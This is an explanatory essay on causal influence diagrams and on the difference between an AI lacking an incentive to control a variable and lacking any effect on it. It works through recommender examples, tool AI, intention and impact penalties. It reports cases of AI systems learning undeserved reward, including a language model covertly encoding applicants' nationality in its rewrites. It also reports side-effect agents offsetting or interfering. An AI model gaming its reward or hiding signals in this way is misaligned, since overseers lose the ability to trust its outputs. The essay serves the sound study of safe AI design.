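# Having no incentive to control a variable versus having no effect on it

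## The two properties and the diagrams used to state them

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each person on a platform sees. Developers usually train it to maximise something they can count, such as clicks. Suppose that a recommender's users click equally often whatever they come to believe about politics. Changing their opinions would not increase clicks, so the recommender has no incentive to do it. It may still change their opinions, because the posts that get the most clicks can also be persuasive. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes such a case, in which videos shift viewers' preferences, but viewers would have wanted to click on them before any shift.

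Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, found an extreme case of the same thing in a simulation where users become slightly more interested in every topic a recommender shows them. One policy picked topics at random. Random choices serve no goal, but the users' preferences still drifted. The drift follows from a rule written into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how easily real people's tastes change.

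*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on real people. The experiment assigned active US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The treatment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved a combined index of their views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on partisanship or hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off for people already used to it had no comparable effect.

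The experiment measures the feed's effect on opinions. Survey answers cannot show whether the ranking software had an incentive to change those opinions. Establishing that would require knowing the software's objective and whether changing people's opinions furthered it.

### The weaker and the stronger property

For any system and any variable in the world, one can ask whether influencing the variable would help the system do better on its objective, and how much the system's actions change the variable.

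If the answer to the first question is no, the system has no *control incentive* (in full, instrumental control incentive) on the variable, which is the weaker of the two properties. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a control incentive in terms of what the best available policies gain through the variable. "Incentive" here describes an objective and an environment taken together and implies nothing about desires or inner states. It applies in the same way to a neural network and a lookup table.

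A system's *effect* on a variable is the difference between the variable's value under the system's policy and its value under a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed or no answer at all. Having no large effect on a variable is a stronger property than having no incentive to control it.

A lorry driver who wakes a street at five in the morning gains nothing from waking it. Waking the street is a side effect, meaning an effect that does not serve the objective. The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that even if every optimal policy pushes a variable the same way, there is no control incentive on that variable if it has no influence on anything the system scores.

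The words "weaker" and "stronger" reflect how much each property offers the people affected. If a recommender hardens a user's opinions, it helps the user little that the recommender had no incentive to do so. Logically, though, neither property implies the other. Carey notes that when designers penalise a system for moving a variable away from its baseline, they give it an incentive to control that variable by holding it still. Such a system could have a control incentive and almost no effect on the variable.

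### Where tool AI comes in

A tool AI is an AI system that answers, predicts or recommends, and that its designers intend to have no goals of its own about the state of the world. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky contrasted this with an agent, which would calculate the best action and then carry it out. A tool can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky argued that because it has no overarching "want", there is no reason to expect it to display its results in a deliberately deceptive way.

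Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed current version of this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a system called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement about the world is true. They call the predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They intend to achieve this by never rewarding or selecting a candidate predictor during training for what its published predictions cause. Its predictions may still have considerable effects. They expect it to forecast the consequences of its own answers, and they add a separate guardrail that withholds an answer when the forecast harm of releasing it is too high.

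The claim that a tool AI is safe because it does not want anything fits the weaker property, having no incentive to control a variable. Karnofsky's conclusion is similarly narrow, since it rules out only *intentional* manipulation. But people who ask whether a system is safe usually want to know what will happen to them, which is a question about the stronger property, having no effect, or something close to it. If a route planner sends enough drivers down one residential street, the street fills with cars, and the residents are no better off because the planner had no incentive to affect them.

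So the argument is incomplete on either reading. On the weaker reading, it still needs a reason why the variable will not change for the worse if the system gains nothing by changing it. On the stronger reading, showing that the system has no incentive to change the variable is not enough, because a recommender can have no incentive to change opinions and still change them a great deal.

### Causal influence diagrams

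Deciding whether a system has either property requires an exact description of what influences what. A causal influence diagram provides this by representing a decision problem as a graph, with one node for each variable and arrows between nodes that never form a loop. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues used them instead to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once its developers have trained it to pursue an objective in a particular environment.

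The nodes come in three kinds. A *decision node*, usually drawn as a rectangle, stands for something the system chooses, such as which post to show. A *utility node*, usually drawn as a diamond, stands for something that counts toward the system's objective, such as a click, and no arrow leaves it. Everything else, such as the user's opinion, is a *chance node*, which Everitt and colleagues call a structure node.

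An arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly influences the second, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the system observes before it chooses. If a recommender can see a user's past clicks, an arrow runs from past clicks to the choice of post. A *directed path* is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forwards. The decision may influence the user's opinion if a directed path runs from the decision to the opinion, and cannot influence it otherwise.

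The diagram represents a model in which every chance node and utility node has a rule for computing its value. The rule uses the nodes that point into it and a random term for whatever the diagram omits, such as the user's mood or the time of day. The decision node has no rule until the system supplies one, called its *policy*. A policy fixes which decision the system takes for each thing it might observe, and it may include some randomness. Adding a policy completes the model, so one can compute the policy's *expected utility*, the average score it would earn. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on expected utility, and there can be several. Real systems only approximate an optimal policy, so an analysis based on optimal policies describes what an objective rewards when a system pursues it as well as possible.

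Two further operations let an analyst use the model to answer "what if" questions. The first is an *intervention*, which sets a variable by force. If X is the user's opinion, the intervention do(X = 0) replaces the rule for X with the constant 0, so the arrows into X no longer have any effect. Variables downstream of X respond to the new value, and the rest of the model stays the same. Setting a variable differs from observing it. An analyst who observes that a reader is calm learns something about which post the reader probably saw, but making the reader calm provides no such information.

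The second operation gives the value a variable would have had under another decision. X_d is the value X takes when an intervention sets the decision to d and all the random terms stay as they were. Because the random terms stay fixed, X_d describes the same reader on the same day, not an average over many readers. Logs don't contain the value for a decision the system did not take, so that value has to come from the model.

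### A recommender with two posts

The smallest example that can separate the two properties has one decision, one opinion and one possible click. A recommender shows a reader one of two posts on the same subject, a plain one or a heated one. The reader arrives with an opinion X equal to 0. The plain post leaves X at 0, and the heated post moves it to 1, which stands for a more extreme version of the same view. Then the reader clicks or does not. The utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is simply the probability of a click. (It may help to think of "a post" as a few weeks of posts in one style, with the click coming at the end.)

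Every reader starts at X = 0, so the recommender has nothing to observe, and a policy is either a choice of post or a weighted coin toss between the two. X would be 0 under the plain post (X_plain = 0) and 1 under the heated post (X_heated = 1), whichever post the reader actually saw.

Readers click the plain post with probability 0.5 whatever their opinion. Their response to the heated post differs across three cases.

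| | Plain post, any X | Heated post, X = 0 | Heated post, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In Case A, the heated post puts off a reader who still holds the original opinion and attracts one whose opinion has shifted. In Case B, it gets the same number of clicks from both readers. In Case C, it gets more clicks than the plain post from either reader, and does even better with the one whose opinion has shifted.

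The column for a heated post at X = 0 gives the probability of a click if the recommender shows the heated post and an intervention holds the opinion where the plain post would have left it. This situation never arises while the recommender runs normally, because the heated post moves X to 1 before the reader decides whether to click.

In all three cases, the heated post gets more clicks than the plain one after it has had its full effect on opinion (0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, against 0.5). Always showing the heated post is therefore the only optimal policy in each case, and it leaves every reader at X = 1.

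The diagram for Case B has three nodes, with one arrow from the post to the opinion and another from the post to the click. No arrow leaves the opinion, because the probability of a click does not depend on it. The only directed path from the decision (the post) to the utility (the click) is therefore the arrow between them.

Case A needs a third arrow, from opinion to click, because a reader's opinion now affects their response to the heated post. Two directed paths therefore connect the decision to the utility, one directly from post to click and the other from post to opinion to click.

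Cases A and C have the same diagram. A causal influence diagram shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly, so any difference between A and C has to come from the numbers in the table. Everitt and colleagues count this omission as both a strength and a weakness of the method, because an analyst can draw conclusions about a system's incentives without knowing the quantities involved, but cannot compare how strong two incentives are.

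## Having no incentive to control a variable

The two-post recommender behaves identically in Cases A, B and C, but the cases differ in how much the heated post's clicks depend on the change of opinion it causes. If the clicks depend on that change at all, the recommender has a control incentive on opinion. To check this, one has to determine how many clicks the heated post would get if it did not change readers' opinions.

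### The definition

Let U be the system's utility and d a decision it could have made instead. Then U_{X_d} is the utility the system would get if X alone took the value it would have had under d, while the system's actual decision still affected everything else. Everitt and colleagues call this a nested counterfactual, because it puts one "what if" inside another.

Computing U_{X_d} takes two runs of the model with the same random terms. In the first run, the analyst sets the decision to d and records the value of X. In the second, the system follows its own policy, but the analyst forces X to the recorded value. U_{X_d} is the utility in the second run.

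There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, there is an alternative decision d for which

E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

Here E_π is the average over the random terms when the system follows π, and o is what the system observed before deciding. The right-hand side is the system's expected utility as things are. The left-hand side is its expected utility when the analyst replaces only the decision's influence on X with the influence another decision would have had.

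Everitt and colleagues' formula does not specify how to choose d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the definition, in which one suitable d and one observation o that can occur are enough. A recommender that sees past clicks could therefore have an incentive to control the opinions of some readers and not others.

The recommender with two posts observes nothing, so o drops out, and the only alternative to the heated post is the plain one.

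| | Clicks on heated post as things are | Clicks on heated post with opinion held at 0 | Control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Case B | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Case C | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |

Case B has only the weaker property, because the recommender has no incentive to control opinion but still moves every reader to the more extreme view. In Case C, holding the opinion at 0 reduces the heated post's clicks by a quarter, to 0.6, so the recommender has an incentive to control opinion. But 0.6 is still more than the plain post's 0.5, so the recommender would show the heated post even if the post had no effect on opinion.

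The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the quantity behind this comparison a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a decision's effect on an outcome that passes through one chosen variable. Carey notes that nobody can observe it directly, so estimating it from data requires further assumptions.

The inequality covers differences in either direction. Suppose the heated post got 0.8 from readers at X = 0 and 0.6 from readers at X = 1, with the plain post still at 0.5. Showing the heated post would still be optimal, but the shift in opinion would reduce the recommender's clicks. That also counts as a control incentive.

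The words "every optimal policy" matter when policies tie. Suppose the heated post got 0.4 at X = 0 and 0.5 at X = 1, so that both posts got 0.5 in practice. A recommender that always showed the plain post would gain nothing through opinion, because readers click that post equally often whatever they believe. One such optimal policy is enough to rule out a control incentive. But training could equally produce a recommender that shows the heated post, which would get only 0.4 without the shift in opinion. So when there is no control incentive, the system *can* do as well as possible without gaining anything through X, but in a tie it may still gain something that way.

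### Reading incentives off a diagram

Often nobody knows the numbers, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can sometimes show whether there is a control incentive. A diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In Case B no arrow leaves the opinion, so an analyst can rule out the incentive without knowing any click rates. Path-specific objectives, which credit a decision only for effects that bypass a chosen variable, work by removing the path through that variable.

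The first half of the proof shows that the criterion is *sound*, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive. Without such a path, either the decision cannot reach X or X cannot reach a utility node. In the first case, X has the same value under every decision, so forcing it to X_d changes nothing. In the second, the utility stays the same whatever value the analyst forces on X. Either way, U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the random terms, so the two averages are equal and there is no incentive.

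This half of the proof applies to every policy, optimal or not. If the path is missing, no policy gains or loses anything through X. An absence of incentive established from the diagram is therefore more robust than one that depends on the numbers, as in the tie above, where one of the optimal policies did gain through opinion.

The other half shows that the criterion is *complete*, meaning that no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more. For any diagram with such a path, one can build a model that has the incentive. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X is forced to the value it would have had if the decision were 0, the variables after X copy that 0, and the utility drops from 1 to 0.

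A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If readers at X = 1 in Case B clicked the plain post with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, clicks would depend on opinion, so the diagram would need an arrow from opinion to click, which would create the path. But the recommender would still show the heated post, which both kinds of reader click with probability 0.6, so there would be no control incentive. Carey noted in 2024 that nobody had yet established how often such a path comes with an actual incentive.

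A path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In Case A, the recommender loses 0.3 if opinion is held at 0, but it would still have a control incentive if it lost only 0.001. A developer who finds such a path still has to measure how much the recommender could gain from changing opinions.

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision. When a system makes several, its incentive at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9, 9. The system has an incentive to control the second digit if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever it does next. An analyst can still use the diagram by treating every decision except one as a chance node. Carey shows that if no path runs from the remaining decision through X to a utility node, the system has no control incentive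 on X at that decision, whatever it does at the others.

Correctly finding that a system has no incentive to control X may not be reassuring if another variable is a proxy for X. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control one variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another. Suppose a recommender gets more clicks by making readers angry, and the posts that make them angry also harden their political views. The recommender can then harden those views even though the diagram has no path from them to clicks, and so no incentive to control them.

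### Value of control

Decision analysts had a related notion decades before anyone used influence diagrams to study AI safety. A variable has positive *value of control* if the system could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing the variable's rule as well as its own policy. In symbols, where g is a new rule for X that uses the same inputs as the old one:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

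A variable X can have value of control even if the system has no means of changing it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about. In that case, resignation has value of control, but the program has no control incentive on it. They introduced the control incentive because value of control overstates the incentives that shape what a system does.

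The graphical criterion for value of control requires only a directed path from X to a utility node, after the analyst deletes any arrows into the decision that carry no useful information. Any variable that meets the criterion for a control incentive also meets this one. In a model with specific numbers, however, neither notion implies the other. In Case A, opinion has a control incentive but no value of control. The heated post already moves readers to the opinion at which they click most, so a recommender that could set opinions directly would still earn 0.7.

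The names have changed, which can confuse readers of the older papers. Positive value of control was first called an "intervention incentive", and the narrower notion was called a "control incentive". In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues added the word "instrumental" to the latter, after Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected that a system can influence a variable on which it has no control incentive. As they explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, the word marks control as an instrumental goal rather than a side effect. Carey later defined a broader notion, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

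### Intention

Intention, unlike a control incentive, is a feature of an agent and depends on what the agent believes and why it acted. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the rough idea that someone who acts intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. They define intention relative to the agent's own probabilities and preferences.

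In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for AI systems. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

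Another familiar example from philosophy shows why beliefs matter. Louis is driving to kill his uncle and is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian. He believed the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. A control incentive, by contrast, depends on how the world actually works, or at least on the analyst's best model of it. A system with false beliefs could therefore have either the incentive or the intention without the other.

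Ward and colleagues also criticize Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition because it lets an agent intend an outcome that it cannot influence. They describe a recommender that gets a high score when its user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The earlier definition counts the user falling asleep as intended because it is the best outcome the recommender could get. Ward and colleagues' replacement counts an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision causes it according to the agent's own model.

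Intention and the control incentive have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, but they can give different answers once the model's probabilities and utilities are specified. Carey distinguishes two tests for intention. The *additive* test, which matches the notions of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and in Ward and colleagues, checks whether the rejected policy would do at least as well as the chosen one if it had the chosen policy's effect on X. The *subtractive* test checks whether the chosen policy would do no better than the rejected one if it had the rejected policy's effect on X.

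Both tests are easy to run on the two-post recommender, if its beliefs match the click rates in the example. In Case A, readers click the plain post with probability 0.5 even if their opinion has shifted, which is short of the heated post's 0.7. The additive test finds no intention to shift opinion. But with opinion held at 0, the heated post falls to 0.4, below the plain post's 0.5, so the subtractive test does find one. In Case C the heated post falls only to 0.6 and still wins, and neither test finds an intention. (The full definitions consider sets of variables and look for the smallest set that closes the gap, but that does not change these results.)

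So in Case C, the recommender has a control incentive on opinion but no intention to change it. It gets more clicks because opinions shift, but the shift is not why it selects the heated post. That difference might matter to someone deciding whether to blame the recommender's operator.

### The same system drawn two ways

Every verdict so far depends on a diagram, and analysts sometimes have a choice of diagrams. Carey gives an example in which the decision D is 0 or 1 and X always equals D. In one diagram the utility is X + D, and in the other it is 2D, with no arrow from X to the utility. The two models produce identical data under any policy, and in both the optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 2. But if D stays at 1 and X takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the utility falls to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second, so only the first has a control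 incentive on X. One of the diagrams in this example is wrong, and an experiment that forced X to 0 while D was 1 would show which.

Carey credits a harder example to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It concerns *Q-learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. The system observes the current state S and chooses an action D. The action affects the future state S′, which determines the reward R.

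The natural way to draw this system is with the reward as the utility node. A directed path then runs from the action through the future state to the reward, so a control incentive on the future state is possible. But one could also treat only the part of the system that picks the highest estimate as the agent. The utility node is then the estimate itself, which depends on the current state and the action, not on anything that happens afterwards. The action still changes the future state, but no path leads from the future state to the estimate, so there is no control incentive on the future state and the effect on it counts as a side effect.

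The same program still picks the same actions with the same results, and Carey warns that any harmful influence on the future state "may still be finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

Suppose the recommender in Case A were a Q-learner. After enough trial and error, it would estimate 0.5 for the plain post and 0.7 for the heated one, so it would show the heated post. In the redrawn diagram, forcing a reader's opinion to 0 leaves the stored estimate at 0.7, so there is no control incentive on opinion. But the estimate is 0.7 only because the heated post shifts opinions. If opinions had stayed at 0 throughout training, the system would have learned 0.4 instead and would now show the plain post. The estimate depends on opinion through training, which the redrawn diagram leaves out.

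One possible remedy is to test the diagram by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes algorithms that use data from interventions to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are utilities. The paper treats an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if relevant features of its environment changed. In Case A, researchers could stop the heated post from shifting opinions, retrain the recommender and see whether it switched to the plain post.

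The method does this by adding *mechanism variables*, which stand for the rules that govern the ordinary variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. It writes essentially the same causal model of a mouse example from *Discovering Agents* with and without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version. So although experiments can correct a diagram that gets the causes wrong, some choices are still up to the person drawing it. Anyone who claims that a system has no control incentive on a variable should also have to defend their choice of utility node.

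The source of a score also matters in practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA*, a training method intended to stop AI systems from learning elaborate schemes for getting undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future. Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to show that ordinary training creates a control incentive on every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the current step.

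They then tested what happens if the overseer's judgement depends on outcomes. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, before a second step accepted or rejected them. They had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. When another language model rated the rewritten applications, the loan decisions did not depend on nationality. When the approval was instead based on the decision a frozen decision-maker made from each rewritten application, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. As with the Q-learner, the system was maximising a score for a single step, but the score reflected what that step would lead to.

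### The stated objective and the trained system

Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA removes only the incentive that training provides for such schemes and does not guarantee that the trained system will avoid them. For instance, a model that developers have given a "character" may pursue schemes that its training never directly rewarded.

The same caution applies to every use of the criterion. A control incentive is a fact about the policies that are optimal for the objective in the diagram. Training produces a network that did well on that objective in the situations it encountered during training, but the network may have learned a different goal that scored just as well in those situations.

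Ward and colleagues discuss a known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and kept heading for the end. Getting to the end no longer served the stated objective in the altered levels, so a diagram of that objective would show no control incentive on it, even though the agent still went there. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did learn to collect it.

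To detect such cases, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that does not require knowing the system's objective. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour. When researchers put the coin in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still went on to the end of the level, which suggests that getting the coin did not fully explain its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention if the system always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

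Real systems meet those conditions only roughly. In trials on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. For the test to work, the tester has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that the system responds to, which is hard when the only way to intervene is to add a sentence to the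 conversation.

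## Having no effect on a variable, or only a small one

We can't tell how much a system changes a variable just from knowing whether it has an incentive to control that variable, or even whether it intends to. In Case B, the recommender has no control incentive on opinion but still moves every reader from 0 to 1. A designer who wants the recommender to have no large effect on opinion has to ask for that separately, and has to specify a baseline to compare with, a distance to measure the difference and a threshold above which the difference counts as large.

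Whether a system has an effect on a variable can depend on the baseline. The recommender in Case B changes each reader's opinion by 1 compared with a feed of plain posts, but not at all compared with a rival site that also shows only heated posts. The baseline also matters in Gauthier and colleagues' feed experiment, where switching the algorithm on moved people's views but switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm may therefore have had a noticeable effect on long-standing users compared with never having used it, but almost none compared with turning it off today.

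The size of the effect also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose half of a site's readers would hold opinion 0 under the baseline and half would hold opinion 1, and the site's posts switch every reader to the other opinion. Measured reader by reader, the effect is 1, the largest possible. But the share of readers holding each opinion is the same as under the baseline, so comparing only the totals would show no effect.

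As for the threshold, few people would notice if a friend's politics shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, as views did in the feed experiment. But the same shift across a whole electorate might decide a close vote.

### Impact incentives

Carey combines the three choices in a definition that covers side effects as well as effects that serve the objective. Let π′ be the baseline policy, δ the distance and c a threshold greater than 0. X_π(ε) is the value X takes under policy π when the random terms have the values ε. There is an *impact incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π,

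E[δ(X_π(ε), X_π′(ε))] > c for some ε

One setting of the random terms is enough, so there can be an impact incentive even if only a few readers change their minds. (As printed, the definition covers only variables that the decision cannot reach, and the system could have no effect on those. This must be a slip, because the theorem that follows requires the opposite.)

In Case B, with the plain post as the baseline, the distance is 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. The word "incentive" is slightly misleading here, because the recommender gains nothing from the change of opinion.

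A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision. Unlike a control incentive, an impact incentive doesn't require a path through X to the utility. Case B admits an impact incentive on the opinion because arrows lead from the post to both the opinion and the click.

The proof has two cases. If X is not downstream of the decision, it has the same value under every policy, so the distance is 0. If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy gets the same score, so all are optimal, including the baseline policy, whose distance from itself is 0. To show that the criterion rules out as much as a diagram can, Carey builds a model in which X and the utility both copy a decision of 0 or 1. The only optimal decision is 1, which changes X from its value under a baseline of 0.

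A system without an impact incentive can still have a large effect. An impact incentive means that *every* optimal policy has a large effect, so its absence means only that *some* optimal policy has a small one. For example, a recommender that scored the same whatever it showed would have no impact incentive on opinion, but it could still show heated posts all day. Similarly, if two posts tie for the most clicks and only one of them changes opinions, the recommender may still show that one. Having little or no effect is a stronger property, and it depends on the policy the system actually follows.

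Measuring that policy's effect on each reader requires knowing what the same reader would have believed under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, because a randomised experiment can estimate both distributions. However, this comparison misses changes that cancel out, such as the swap described above. The measure Carey mentions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, would also be infinite in Case B, because the heated post produces an opinion that never occurs under the plain one.

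### Four combinations of incentive and effect

If no directed path leads from the decision to X, the system has neither an effect on X nor an incentive to control it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision can change how many students attend and how well they do in the test, but in their diagram it does not affect how many are ill.

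Where there is a path, a small effect does not rule out a control incentive. Suppose the designers of the Case B recommender subtract 0.2 from its score whenever X moves away from 0. The heated post now scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the plain post still scores 0.5, so the recommender shows the plain post and opinions don't change. But the score now depends on opinion. If an analyst kept the plain post and forced X to 1, its value under the heated post, the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The recommender therefore now has a control incentive to hold opinion still.

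| | Little or no effect on X | Large effect on X |
|---|---|---|
| **No control incentive on X** | The lecturer's decision, where X is the number of students who are ill | Case B, where the heated post gets 0.6 whether or not opinion shifts |
| **Control incentive on X** | Case B with a penalty of 0.2, where the plain post wins by 0.5 to 0.4 | Case A, where the heated post gets 0.7 if opinion shifts and 0.4 if it does not |

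The penalty has to be large enough to change the recommender's choice. If the designers subtract only 0.05, the heated post earns 0.55 and is still the best choice. Readers still end up at 1, so the designers haven't gained the stronger property. They have also lost the weaker one, because the recommender would now earn 0.6 if opinion stayed at 0, which gives it a control incentive on opinion.

### Penalties for impact

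Several research groups have tried to secure the stronger property with penalties of this kind. Most of them want to protect the whole environment and not one variable such as opinion, because designers cannot list in advance everything they want an agent to leave alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

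total reward = specified reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

where d is the distance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take as their baseline a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world some probability, they imagine that the starting signal has to cross an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. For the distance, they describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v is one combination of values for all these variables, one version of the penalty is

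R = max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. They compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes because tiny actions can have large consequences that nobody could foresee. For example, an AI might serve apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election. They do not want serving the apricots to count as a high-impact action.

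Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they list several ways the idea could fail. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news may affect economic policy or later AI research. Every strength of the penalty may then either stop the AI from doing anything or allow it a large impact. Several AIs that each have a small impact can also have a large one together. Armstrong and Levinstein use this in a scheme for deflecting an asteroid. Two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser, and each acts as if the other were switched off.

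Armstrong and Levinstein raise another difficulty that applies directly to tool AI. An AI that sends people a useful message will have an impact through that message, so the designers may have to exempt its contents from the penalty. The penalty then blocks other kinds of influence, but they point out that it doesn't make the message itself safe. If a system's only output is an answer, the exemption covers almost every effect the system is meant to have, unless the designers also limit which answers it can give.

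### Interfering and undoing

Later researchers tested penalties on agents in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base their distance on what the agent could still bring about. The *reachability* of a state is a number from 0 to 1 that, in the main version, falls with the number of steps the agent would need to get there. Their distance, *relative reachability*, is the average over all states y of

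max(reachability of y from the baseline state − reachability of y from the current state, 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one. A simpler distance, which measures only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. With that distance, an agent that had to move a box pushed it irretrievably into a corner, because any way of moving the box received the same penalty.

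They combined relative reachability with three baselines, the most obvious of which is the agent's starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because it would have been penalized once the person ate the sushi and states containing it became unreachable. Without any penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time.

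A recommender could interfere with its readers in the same way. Suppose an election campaign moves readers' opinions from 0 to 1 if they see plain posts, while soothing posts, which they click with probability 0.4, would keep their opinions at 0. If the baseline is each reader's starting opinion and the penalty for a change is 0.2, the plain post earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the soothing post earns 0.4. The recommender would then show the soothing post and prevent a change that the campaign would have caused. If the baseline is instead what readers would believe under plain posts, the plain post earns 0.5 and the soothing post earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the recommender would show the plain post and let the campaign change readers' opinions.

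*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a formal test. The analyst removes the reward for the task and keeps only the part of the objective about side effects. If some policy now does better than the baseline policy, there is an *interference incentive*. In the campaign example, with the starting opinion as the baseline, removing the reward for clicks leaves −0.2 for the plain post and 0 for the soothing one, so the penalty gives the recommender a reason to interfere.

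A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This solves the sushi problem, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it causes another problem when the task is to change what would have happened. In a second gridworld from 2018, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. With this baseline and the main version of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is a broken vase, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. A tutoring program with the same baseline would have a reason to make its pupils forget their lessons after the exam.

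In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used a *stepwise* baseline to remove the incentive for offsetting. At each step, this baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalized once, when it removes the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. In the gridworlds with the sushi and the vase, relative reachability also worked well with a stepwise baseline.

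### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

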